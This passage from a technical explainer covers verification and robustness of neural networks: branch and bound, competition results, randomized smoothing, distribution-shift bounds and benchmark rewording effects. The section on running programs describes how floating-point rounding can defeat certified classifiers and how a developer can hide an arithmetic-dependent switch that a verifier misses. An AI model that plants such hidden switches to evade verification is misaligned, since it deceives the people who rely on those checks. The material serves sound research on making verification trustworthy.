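If a bracket is too wide to settle the question, the verifier can split the problem. Suppose it uses the lower line 0, which gives the bracket 0 to 2, but needs to prove that f never exceeds 1. It splits the interval at x = 0. On the left half ReLU(x) = 0, so f(x) = x + 1, which lies between 0 and 1. On the right half ReLU(x) = x, so f(x) = 1. Neither half needs an approximation, so together they give the exact range, 0 to 1.

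This is branch and bound, the same repeated bounding and splitting that Li used for component reliabilities. Each split usually fixes the sign of one neuron's input, as it does here. The search ends when the verifier has proved every part or found a counterexample.

Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits needed. In the example, linear bounds needed only one split. With interval arithmetic alone, the right half still gives 0 to 2, because x + 1 lies between 1 and 2 and x lies between 0 and 1. Cutting that half into k equal pieces lowers the upper bound to 1 + 1/k, so even 100 pieces leave it at 1.01.

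Verifiers can also split the problem by which pixels change. Deng and colleagues prove groups of pixels safe at once, since a proof that covers changes to three pixels also covers changes to any two of them. For example, three proofs, each covering three pixels, are enough for all six pairs that four pixels can form. With up to five changed pixels, their method verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on small fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, the usual type for images, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the best earlier method.

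### Why exact verification is hard

Each neuron whose input can be either positive or negative may double the number of cases. With 300 such neurons, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds eliminate most of them in practice, but no known method avoids exponential growth on every network. Shmuel and Katz note that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so a fast method that worked on all of them would also solve a large family of other hard problems quickly.

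One of those problems, 3-SAT, shows why. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each of v variables satisfies c conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron, ReLU(B − A − C), gives 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. If the network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons' outputs, one per condition, it equals 1 only if every condition holds.

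The inputs must also be exactly 0 or 1. For each variable, two more neurons compute ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1), which is 0 at A = 0 and A = 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these terms. Deciding whether any input makes the first output 1 and the second 0 is the same as solving the 3-SAT problem. The network needs only one layer of c + 2v neurons.

The number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The number of neurons that can switch on or off within the permitted range of inputs matters more. A huge network can be easy to verify if the permitted changes to the input are tiny.

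### The 2026 verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen verifiers performed on the same problems. The organisers ran the tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Each problem consisted of a network, a claim about its outputs and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and earned nothing for an undecided problem. The organisers then rescaled the points so that each set of related problems had equal weight.

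The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, and PyRAT third with 2,679. A team at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, tries an attack and then linear bounds, without splitting. It solved 1,551 instances, or 46%, though it also ran without a GPU.

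Nearly a third of the instances concerned tiny sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved all of these. On the rest, it solved 91%.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Encoded 3-SAT problems | 100 to 35,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
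| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

*Results of α,β-CROWN on selected sets of instances.*

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about VGGNet16, the largest network. These claims covered changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The small vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, but they accounted for 77 of α,β-CROWN's 209 failures. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, use an attention mechanism that multiplies computed quantities together, so straight lines fit it less well than they fit ReLU.

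These instances were also hard because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the set, had removed images that a simple linear method could easily verify and images on which an attack succeeded. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 instances, but the set had almost no counterexamples, so a false proof would be difficult to detect. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers rejected.

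Verifiers can prove properties besides robustness. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 claims in another set, about networks that help run databases and video streams. Some of these claims state that the output rises with an input, the kind of monotonicity that testers of benchmark scores have to assume.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Worst-case accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly against an attacker who always finds a damaging change if one exists. Certified accuracy, the share that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves safe, is a lower bound on it. Accuracy under attack, the share that the network still classifies correctly under the attacks someone has tried, is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on more images.

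Ladner and colleagues give results for six image classifiers whose training was designed to make proofs easier. For each classifier, α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 images. Counting every timed-out image as safe gives an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy.

| Images and largest change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 72.6% |
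| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 36.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 30.2% |

*Four of the six classifiers. The ceiling is certified accuracy plus the share of images that timed out.*

At 2/255, the wider network has the lower certified accuracy but may be more robust, because α,β-CROWN timed out on 14% of its images. At 8/255, the upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy are only 1.3 points apart, so faster verifiers would hardly raise the certified accuracy. It is limited by the classifier itself, which gets 43% of unaltered images wrong. Networks trained only to withstand attacks are usually more accurate under attack, but verifiers can prove much less about them.

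The competition also shows how close an attack can come to the true worst case. On the sentence classifiers, where the best tools settled every instance, SuperSimple's standard attack found all 662 counterexamples. On the 3-SAT networks, it found 34 of 50. It found none in a set whose designers had hidden counterexamples from this kind of attack, while α,β-CROWN found 45. An attack's failure to find a counterexample can therefore be good evidence that an ordinary network has none, but it is weak evidence if the developer may have hidden one.

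### Randomized smoothing

Verifiers have to follow every neuron, which limits the networks they can handle. Randomized smoothing avoids this by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the original network on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the top class with probability p, and p is above one half, then no change to the input smaller than

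R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28. With σ = 0.5, the radius R is therefore 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case. Moving the input by a distance r shifts its noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. The top class loses the most probability if a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift separates it from all other classes. Its probability then falls from Φ(1.28), or 90%, to Φ(1.28 − r/σ). With σ = 0.5, a change of 0.5 lowers it to 61%, and a change of 0.64 lowers it to 50%.

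Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a radius of 0.64 protects against any attacker who can change each value by just under 3/255.

The guarantee is statistical because nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so a tester has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. If 900 of 1,000 copies receive the top class, the tester can say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.87, and the radius drops from 0.64 to about 0.56. Even if all 1,000 agree, the radius cannot exceed about 1.23, because the sample may have missed rare disagreements. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius reaches about 1.9.

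The result covers every input within the radius, which testing a random sample of settings cannot do. It can be wrong only if the tester drew an unrepresentative sample of noise. But each certified answer can take thousands of runs of the network, and the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier.

### From the proof to the running program

Most verifiers treat a network as a formula with exact numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation. Wong, Sun and Sinha (2026) state in *Induced Numerical Instability* that rounding changes a number by up to one part in 2²⁴ (about 17 million) in 32-bit single precision, and by up to one part in 2,048 in 16-bit half precision.

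The two-neuron example shows how this can make a program violate a proven bound when inputs are large. For every positive x, the exact value of f(x) is 1. But in single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so the program returns 0 at x = 2²⁴. A verifier could correctly prove that the formula gives 1 for every x from 0 to 20 million, and the program would still violate that bound.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to fool image classifiers that a complete verifier had certified. They first darkened an image until removing another ten-millionth of its original brightness would lose the certificate. They then found the permitted change that brought the network closest to a wrong answer. Finally, they added random changes of up to 0.0000002 to the pixels until accumulated rounding error made the network's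 answer wrong. They constructed such images for several ways of running a network on ordinary processors and GPUs, searching separately for each because the rounding errors differed. The attack works only on images that the verifier barely certifies, so it doesn't suggest that most certificates are wrong.

A malicious developer can do far more damage by hiding a switch in a network that reacts to how a computer does arithmetic, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A sum such as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ can act as the switch, because it equals 1 in exact arithmetic and 0 in single precision. The verifier then analyses a harmless network, while the deployed one can give wrong answers for most inputs. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

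Giving the verifier more digits does not help, because the deployed network still rounds. Some verifiers round the ends of every interval outwards, but this also fails if the machine may add numbers in a different order from the verifier. In double precision (64 bits), calculating 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 from left to right involves no rounding, so interval arithmetic gives exactly 1. A machine that calculates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can get 0, which is outside the proved interval. The order can vary between machines and between runs, and Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that remains sound when the order varies at random.

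A proof can cover the running program if it allows for the rounding errors from every order of operations the machine might use. Another option is to build the network with fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point and make rounding errors easier to bound.

The competition's organisers also changed how they treated rounding in 2026. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a claim, another could refute it, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 they required a counterexample's input to meet the limits exactly and ran the network on that input in one fixed software environment. If the output came within 10⁻⁴ of violating the claim, the tool that submitted the counterexample still received full points, but the organisers did not treat the result as evidence against a tool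 that had reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could still give different results in another environment.

### What verifiers have proved for language models

The sentence classifiers in the competition come closest to language models. One deals with users who ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other with medical queries. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the small classifier takes a 30-number version of that list. The benchmark's designers reworded each sentence in many ways and drew the smallest box that contained the numbers for all the rewordings. The verifier had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

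The 418 proofs do not cover errors inside Sentence-BERT, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. Each of the 662 counterexamples is a point in the box that may not correspond to any real sentence.

None of the sets that Ladner and colleagues describe includes a model that writes text. The team behind NeuralSAT, which came fourth, has begun work on such models with ZonoGPT (2026), a method intended for large GPT models. Depth is one obstacle, because if each of 32 layers can at most double a difference, the guaranteed limit for the whole model is a factor of 2³², or about 4.3 billion, which is too large to prove anything useful. Wong and colleagues point out that training each layer to have a small slope does not scale well. Across hundreds of layers, the combined limit tends to explode or vanish, and strict limits make the model less capable.

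Text also has no obvious equivalent of a small change in brightness. A proof can instead cover a list of permitted word substitutions, but five options for each of 20 words make 95 trillion sentences. A box around the options covers them all, but it also includes many points that don't correspond to any sentence, which loosens the bounds. If the model writes an answer of 500 tokens, the proof also has to cover 500 successive choices, each of which depends on the earlier ones.

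Randomized smoothing can handle larger models, because it needs only their answers. But the formula for R assumes normally distributed noise, which a tester can add to pixel values but not to words. The method also relies on taking the most common answer, which works for yes-or-no questions but not for long answers, because hardly any two of them will be identical.

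## Bounding accuracy when the data change

A test score measures a model's accuracy on data from the same source as the test. In use, the data often come from a different source, such as another hospital, a newer camera or a different group of users. Verifiers and randomized smoothing cover small changes to one known input, but a new source changes the whole mix of inputs. To bound accuracy on the new mix, a tester needs a limit on how much it differs from the old one.

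### Two bounds from a distance

A distribution gives the probability of every possible case, meaning an input together with its correct answer. Let Q be the distribution of the old data, on which the tester measured the error rate, and P that of the new data. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of cases E:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(E) − Q(E)|, over all sets E.

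It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no cases in common. The cases that the model gets wrong are one such set, and the probability of that set is the error rate. Therefore

|new error rate − old error rate| ≤ TV(P, Q).

If the old error rate is 5% and the distance is 0.1, the new error rate is at most 15%. The distance alone cannot give a better bound, because replacing a tenth of the old data, chosen from cases the model gets right, with cases it gets wrong gives a distance of 0.1 and an error rate of exactly 15%.

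The same rule extends the guarantees from random sampling. Suppose at most 1% of the settings in the sampled distribution score below the worst one observed, and the distribution in actual use is within 0.02 of the sampled one. Then at most 3% of the settings in actual use score below that level.

Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) ln(P(z)/Q(z)),

which sums over all cases z and has the nat as its unit. The data-processing inequality, a lemma in *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017), states that transforming the data can only make two distributions harder to tell apart. One possible transformation keeps nothing about each case except whether the model gets it wrong. If p is the new error rate and q the old one, the divergence that remains is the binary KL divergence, so

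p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ D(P‖Q).

*Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error* (2019) applies this step to any undesirable event. For q = 5% and a divergence of 0.1 nats, the two terms at p = 17.3% are about 0.215 and −0.115 and sum to 0.1. The left side grows as p rises above q, so the new error rate is at most about 17.3%.

The limit depends on the order of P and Q. If the 0.1 nats were D(Q‖P) instead, it would be 20.6%. Converting the divergence into a total variation distance first also makes the limit looser. Pinsker's inequality, the standard conversion, limits the distance to √(0.1/2), or 0.22, and the error rate to 27.4%.

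### Training against the worst distribution

Some shift always reaches the 17.3%: it makes every case that the model gets wrong 3.46 times as common and every other case 0.87 times as common. Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model against such worst cases. Ordinary training minimises the average loss (a number that measures how wrong the answers are) on the training data. The robust version solves

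minimise over models: max E_P[loss], over all P with D(P‖Q) ≤ ρ.

*Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) compares this set of distributions to a ball of radius ρ centred at Q.

Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients live in cities and 10% in the countryside. Model A is wrong for 4% of the city patients and 30% of the rural ones, an average error of 6.6%. Model B is wrong for 8% and 12%, an average of 8.4%. Ordinary training selects A. If the set includes distributions in which up to half the patients are rural, the worst-case error is 17% for A and 10% for B, so robust training selects B despite its higher average error on the original data.

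If the set contains the true new distribution, the worst loss over the set is an upper bound on the new loss. But developers usually centre the ball on a finite sample. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) points out that, for KL and related divergences, such a ball can contain only distributions over the sampled cases, unless it is so large that it contains every distribution. A continuous true distribution therefore lies outside any ball small enough to be useful.

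Small groups also make accuracy hard to bound. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested several correction methods, including a robust method that minimises the worst group's loss. In all but one dataset, the minority groups had only two samples each. A model can get both right by chance, and the validation scores greatly overestimated test performance.

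### Why these bounds are often uninformative

The tester rarely knows the distance. Two samples of a thousand photographs each will usually have no photograph in common, even if they come from the same camera, so comparing how often each photograph occurs would usually give a distance of 1, whatever the true distance is. No practical sample can cover the possible inputs when they are as complex as images or text.

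A program that guesses whether each case comes from the old or new data can give a lower bound on the total variation distance between them. If it is right 95% of the time on an equal mix of the two, the distance is at least 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.9. With an old error rate of 5%, the upper bound on the new error rate is then at least 95%. Real sources are often this easy to tell apart, because a scanner or camera can leave traces in every image, even if those traces have nothing to do with the diagnosis. If the program can't tell the sources apart, a better one might, so its failure sets no upper limit on the distance.

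*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compares real language-model prompts from different months, user groups and places. It uses MAUVE, a score computed from numerical summaries of two collections of text, which approaches 0 as the collections grow apart. The score averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts but only 0.05 between prompts from different places. MAUVE is not a total variation distance, so neither bound can use it.

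They also fine-tuned three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters in 27 ways and compared each with a model whose training data came from the same source as the test prompts. Across 192 such shifts, the models trained on data from a different source lost 73% of the comparisons on average, while equally good models would lose at most half. Training on data from the same source as the prompts therefore helped, but the 73% does not measure a drop in accuracy, since a losing answer can still be correct.

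### What unlabelled data can add

Testers can often collect inputs from the new source but not the correct answers. If a hospital starts to count borderline scans as positive, the correct answers change even though the scans look the same. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that without an assumption linking the old and new sources, testers cannot detect such a change even with unlimited unlabelled inputs.

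The usual assumption is covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and correct answers does not. A tester can then give more weight to old cases whose inputs have become more common, but this reweighting can do harm. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues constructed tasks that look identical in the available data, even though reweighting greatly improves learning on one and ruins it on another.

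Under covariate shift, *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives a bound from the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the old data to turn them into the new. If the expected loss has slope at most L, it rises by at most L times this distance. For example, if L is 4 and the distance is 0.02, the loss rises by at most 0.08. The distance between images from two cameras can be small even if no image could come from both. The tester needs to know the distance and have a proved limit on the slope that is small enough to make the bound useful.

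Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, address differences that a language model's internal summary of a text leaves out, such as who wrote it. They first reweight the old data using the summary, then add an allowance for everything the summary misses:

worst-case loss = reweighted estimate + ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν.

The tester can estimate σ, the typical error in predicting the loss from the summary, and ν, which grows as the weights become more uneven, from the data. The tester has to assume C_Y and C_D, which describe how strongly the missing information affects the loss and the weights, and ρ (here a correlation, not a radius), which describes how closely the two effects are correlated. With σ = 0.4, ν = 1.5, ρ = 1 and both C values at 0.3, the allowance is 0.054. Doubling both C values quadruples it to 0.216. The bound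 is only as reliable as the assumed values, and Lin and colleagues suggest choosing plausible ones by comparison with information that the tester can observe. In their experiments, training against this bound gave better results on new data than reweighting alone.

### Accuracy on the line

Since the proved bounds are so wide, researchers also look for regular patterns in measured results. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classifiers to large neural networks, and tested each on old and new data. For many pairs of datasets, the results lay almost exactly on a line,

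Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a + b · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in randomized smoothing and stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

| Old data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set built the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new test set built the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
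| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

*Fit of the line in results from Miller and colleagues. An R² of 1 means that every model lies exactly on it.*

Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line relating accuracy on old data to accuracy on new data. Suppose one model scores 80% on the old data and 65% on the new, and another scores 90% and 78%. With accuracies plotted on a probit scale, the line through these two points predicts that a third model scoring 95% on the old data will score about 86% on the new. This prediction is far more precise than a total variation bound, but it is not guaranteed, and the tester needs some labelled new data to fit the line.

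### Where the line breaks or reverses

Miller and colleagues found an exception in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer. Its new data come from a hospital that supplied no training images. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored between about 50%, which is no better than guessing, and 95% on images from the new one.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found the reverse relation in the same data. They took ten trained networks and retrained the last layer of each many times, for one to ten passes through the data. For almost every network, longer training slightly raised accuracy on the old hospitals and lowered it on the new one. Pooling the networks and keeping only the versions trained for ten passes hid this pattern, which may explain why earlier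 studies missed it. They also found reversals, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets.

A model that does better than another on the old data can do worse on the new data if it relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer only in the old data. For example, a model trained on few pictures of cows on beaches may identify the animal by its background. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) built shortcuts into text classification tasks and reversed their link to the answer in the new data. Standard training beat a method for finding stable features by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points on the old data in all nine set-ups, but lost to it by 6.9 to 58.1 points on the new data.

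When some training labels are wrong, models that are more accurate on the old data can be less accurate on the new data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region served as a shortcut. With clean labels, accuracy on the old and new data rose together. When the researchers corrupted labels at random and let the models memorise them, models with higher accuracy on the old data had lower accuracy on the new data. To memorise a wrong label, a model has to use irrelevant features, and these can change in the new data. A larger dataset with the same share of wrong labels contains more of them. In a simple simulation, adding data raised accuracy on the old data but lowered it on the new data.

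A good average can also hide a reversal, where models that do better overall do worse on some group of cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for groups of new cases on which models with higher accuracy on the old data did worse, and some of the groups they found made up more than half of the new data (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*). *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that chest X-ray models with better overall results did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity. A search for reversals will find some by chance, but a reversal is harder to dismiss when the patients in the group share a recognisable medical condition.

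The close linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data may partly reflect the choice of benchmarks. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* finds that most leading benchmarks lack the kind of shift that would expose a model's reliance on a harmful shortcut. A tester who expects such a shift therefore has little reason to trust the linear relationship.

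### Equal scores, different models

Models from the same training procedure can behave differently on new data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good test scores but different behaviour elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, and fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model, BiT.

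| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |

*Average accuracy and standard deviation across copies.*

If the scores follow a normal distribution, 50 copies of ResNet-50 would typically span about half a percentage point on ordinary images and 11 points on pixelated ones. Scores on ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the altered ones. D'Amour and colleagues saw similar differences among ten models for detecting eye disease when they used images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Developers therefore have to run such stress tests on the exact model they will deploy, because results from another copy may not carry over.

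### Predicting accuracy without labels

When labels are unavailable, testers can estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence or from how often several models agree. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that after the data shift, confidence may stop tracking accuracy, and agreement can rise even when the answers are consistently wrong. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they failed on datasets with strong shortcuts, where a warning would be most useful.

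Results for language models are mixed. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) finds, across 316 tasks based on data tables, that the spread of a model's predictions on unlabelled cases is a strong signal of how well it will do. But *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) finds that, for long written answers, methods that estimate uncertainty without labelled examples do little better than chance.

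### Abstaining and falling back

A system can also limit the damage by not using every prediction. Suppose it accepts a share c of the model's answers and sends the other cases to a fallback, such as a simple rule or a human expert. If the error rate is at most a among the accepted answers and at most b for the fallback, then

total error rate ≤ c·a + (1 − c)·b.

If at most a = 3% of accepted answers and b = 10% of fallback answers are wrong, the total error rate is at most 3.7% when the system accepts 90% of the answers and 8.6% when it accepts only 20%. This limit never exceeds 10%, however many cases a shift in the data sends to the fallback. But it holds only if the error rate among accepted answers stays at or below 3% after the shift. If the system still accepts 90% of the answers and 40% of those are now wrong, the total error rate can reach 37%.

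Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues, in *When Machine Learning Isn't Sure*, tested the approach on computer systems. One task was to predict how much memory bandwidth Google's servers would use. The best of six ordinary models had an average error of 6.6% on the types of server in its training data and 56% on a new type. The researchers then trained a Bayesian neural network, which produces a range of predictions, and used the width of that range to measure its uncertainty.

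| Servers tested | Average error | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Quartz and Topaz (in the training data) | 8.0% | 1.0 |
| Jade (new) | 12.8% | 1.9 |
| Opal (new) | 11.8% | 3.4 |
| Amber (new) | 56.0% | 15.0 |

An engineer could use the predictions for Jade and Opal and run a slower but more reliable simulation for Amber. In a storage task, the fallback was to send uncertain requests to two drives and use whichever responded first. It handled about 5% of requests and cut the 99.9th-percentile delay by 56%.

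These uncertainty estimates remained reliable under the shifts, but others may not. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that among 56 image classifiers, more accurate ones were better at detecting unfamiliar inputs only up to about 76% accuracy. Above that level, detection tended to worsen as accuracy rose. For language models, *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) presents a method whose confidence estimates remained fairly accurate when the language of the questions changed. Their average error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' own token probabilities, although the method's formal guarantee does not hold under this shift.

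*Certify or Refuse* (2026) examines when a tester can guarantee that a system will answer at least a set share of new cases and keep its error rate on the cases it answers below a target. The tester has labelled old data and unlabelled new inputs, assumes covariate shift, and knows only that no input has become more than B times as common. Under these conditions, no valid procedure can certify every system that comfortably meets the target, however much data the tester collects. Certification becomes possible if the tester commits in advance to a finite list of possible shifts.

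## How rewording a question changes the score

Rewording a question doesn't change its meaning or correct answer, so an ideal system would score the same on every wording. Users word the same question in many ways, but most benchmarks include only one. Verifiers can't yet handle models that write text, so the evidence on rewording comes from tests.

### From one score to a range

A tester writes several new wordings of each question, checks that the correct answer is still the same, and runs the model on every version. The worst-case score counts a question as right only if the model answers all versions correctly, including the original. The best-case score counts it as right if the model answers at least one version correctly.

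Some questions are always right and some are always wrong. The others flip. Negative drift is the share of all questions that the model gets right in the original wording but wrong in at least one rewording. Positive drift is the share that it gets wrong in the original wording but right in at least one rewording. The reported score, which uses only the original wording, includes the always-right questions and those with negative drift. Therefore

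Best = Reported + positive drift,

Worst = Reported − negative drift.

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) applies these identities to results from BenchDrift, the team's program for rewording benchmarks. The open model Phi-4 correctly answered 467 of 500 school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, a reported score of 93.4%. It got 276 of those 467 wrong in at least one rewording, which leaves 191 of the 500, or 38.2%, correct in the worst case. It also got 29 of its 33 failures right in at least one rewording, which raises the best case to 496, or 99.2%.

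These two scores are the lower and upper bounds in the first section's inequality for averages, so every ordinary run of the exam could score far from 38.2%.

### Eight models and about twenty rewordings

Thakur and colleagues tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and MATH-Hard (harder maths problems). One language model wrote the rewordings, another discarded those that changed the correct answer, and a third marked the tested models' answers. This left an average of 20.2 rewordings per problem, with a range of 3 to 92. Across the 24 model-benchmark pairs, the gap between the best and worst case averaged 74.7 percentage points.

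Some kinds of rewording made correct answers wrong much more often than others. Breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions did this to 48.9% of correct answers. Rewriting it in the style of a computer program did it to 41.2%, but also corrected 21.6% of the wrong answers. Adding blank space had the smallest effect, at 11.7%. The most harmful kinds were mostly the same across models. A model's confidence in an answer only roughly predicted whether it would stay correct. Even among the most confident answers, rewording made 18.5% wrong.

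On GSM8K, the two strongest models had the narrowest score ranges, at 61 points, compared with 84 to 88 points for the three weakest. In the worst case, Phi-4 lost 59% of its correct answers, while Mistral-7B, which scored only 48.4% on the original wording, lost 94%. Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models' scores depend most on the wording, but their figures support only the narrower claim that a strong model's flips will mostly be losses, since a model that scores 93% has many correct answers to lose and few to gain.

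### The range widens as rewordings are added

Testing another rewording can never raise the worst-case score or lower the best-case score. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering any version of any problem correctly, independently of the other versions. It would score about 97% with any one wording, but with 20 versions of each problem, it would get only about 54% (0.97²⁰) of the problems right in every version. That figure would be 91% with 3 versions and 6% with 92, so a worst-case score means little unless the number of versions is also reported.

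In BenchDrift's results, the gap between best and worst case widens as more rewordings are tried. Thakur and colleagues drew random subsets of the rewordings and counted how many problems flipped at least once. With the full set, 67.2% of problems flipped. A single rewording flipped 30% of those problems, five flipped 74% and ten flipped 93%. The share of problems that flip should equal the gap, so the gap would be about 20 percentage points with one rewording, 50 with five and 62 with ten. The full set's 67.2% is below the 74.7 points reported elsewhere, perhaps because this analysis used roughly 13 rewordings per problem instead of 20.

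The gap's slower growth towards the end doesn't show that further rewordings would add little, because a subset's result must approach that of the full set as the subset grows. For example, if only one of 13 rewordings makes a problem flip, a random ten of them include it 77% of the time.

The number of rewordings can't explain everything, though, because the damage from one kind of rewording doesn't depend on how many other kinds the tester tries, and even blank space turned far more than 3% of correct answers into wrong ones. Some of those changes may be run-to-run differences, which can occur even with greedy decoding (the next section explains why). Thakur and colleagues ran each version only once, so they could not separate these differences from the effect of the blank space.

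### Rewordings that change the question

A worst-case score also depends on every rewording being fair, since a single faulty version can turn a right answer into a failure. The main example in *The Wording Effect* asks for the total thickness of four books. Phi-4 fails the version that splits the problem into smaller questions, replying that it has too little information. The paper prints that version with part of the text left out, and the printed part gives none of the books' measurements. If the full version doesn't give them either, Phi-4's reply was correct. This kind of rewording also lowered scores the most overall. Other kinds include "content removal" and "added ambiguity", which could easily change what a problem asks.

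Thakur and colleagues did not have people check the rewordings or the marking, but they repeated the experiment with other language models doing the checking and marking. When Mistral-Large did both, average negative drift fell from 45.9% to 36.2%, which raises the average worst-case score by almost ten points. They describe such differences as within their confidence intervals, but the widest interval was only ±4.4 points. The ranking of models by drift hardly changed, so BenchDrift is more reliable for comparing models than for measuring any one model's worst case.

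*Same Question, Different Answers*, by a second team (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), did use human checks. It tested 13 models with about eight rewordings of each GSM8K problem. The two studies have four models in common.

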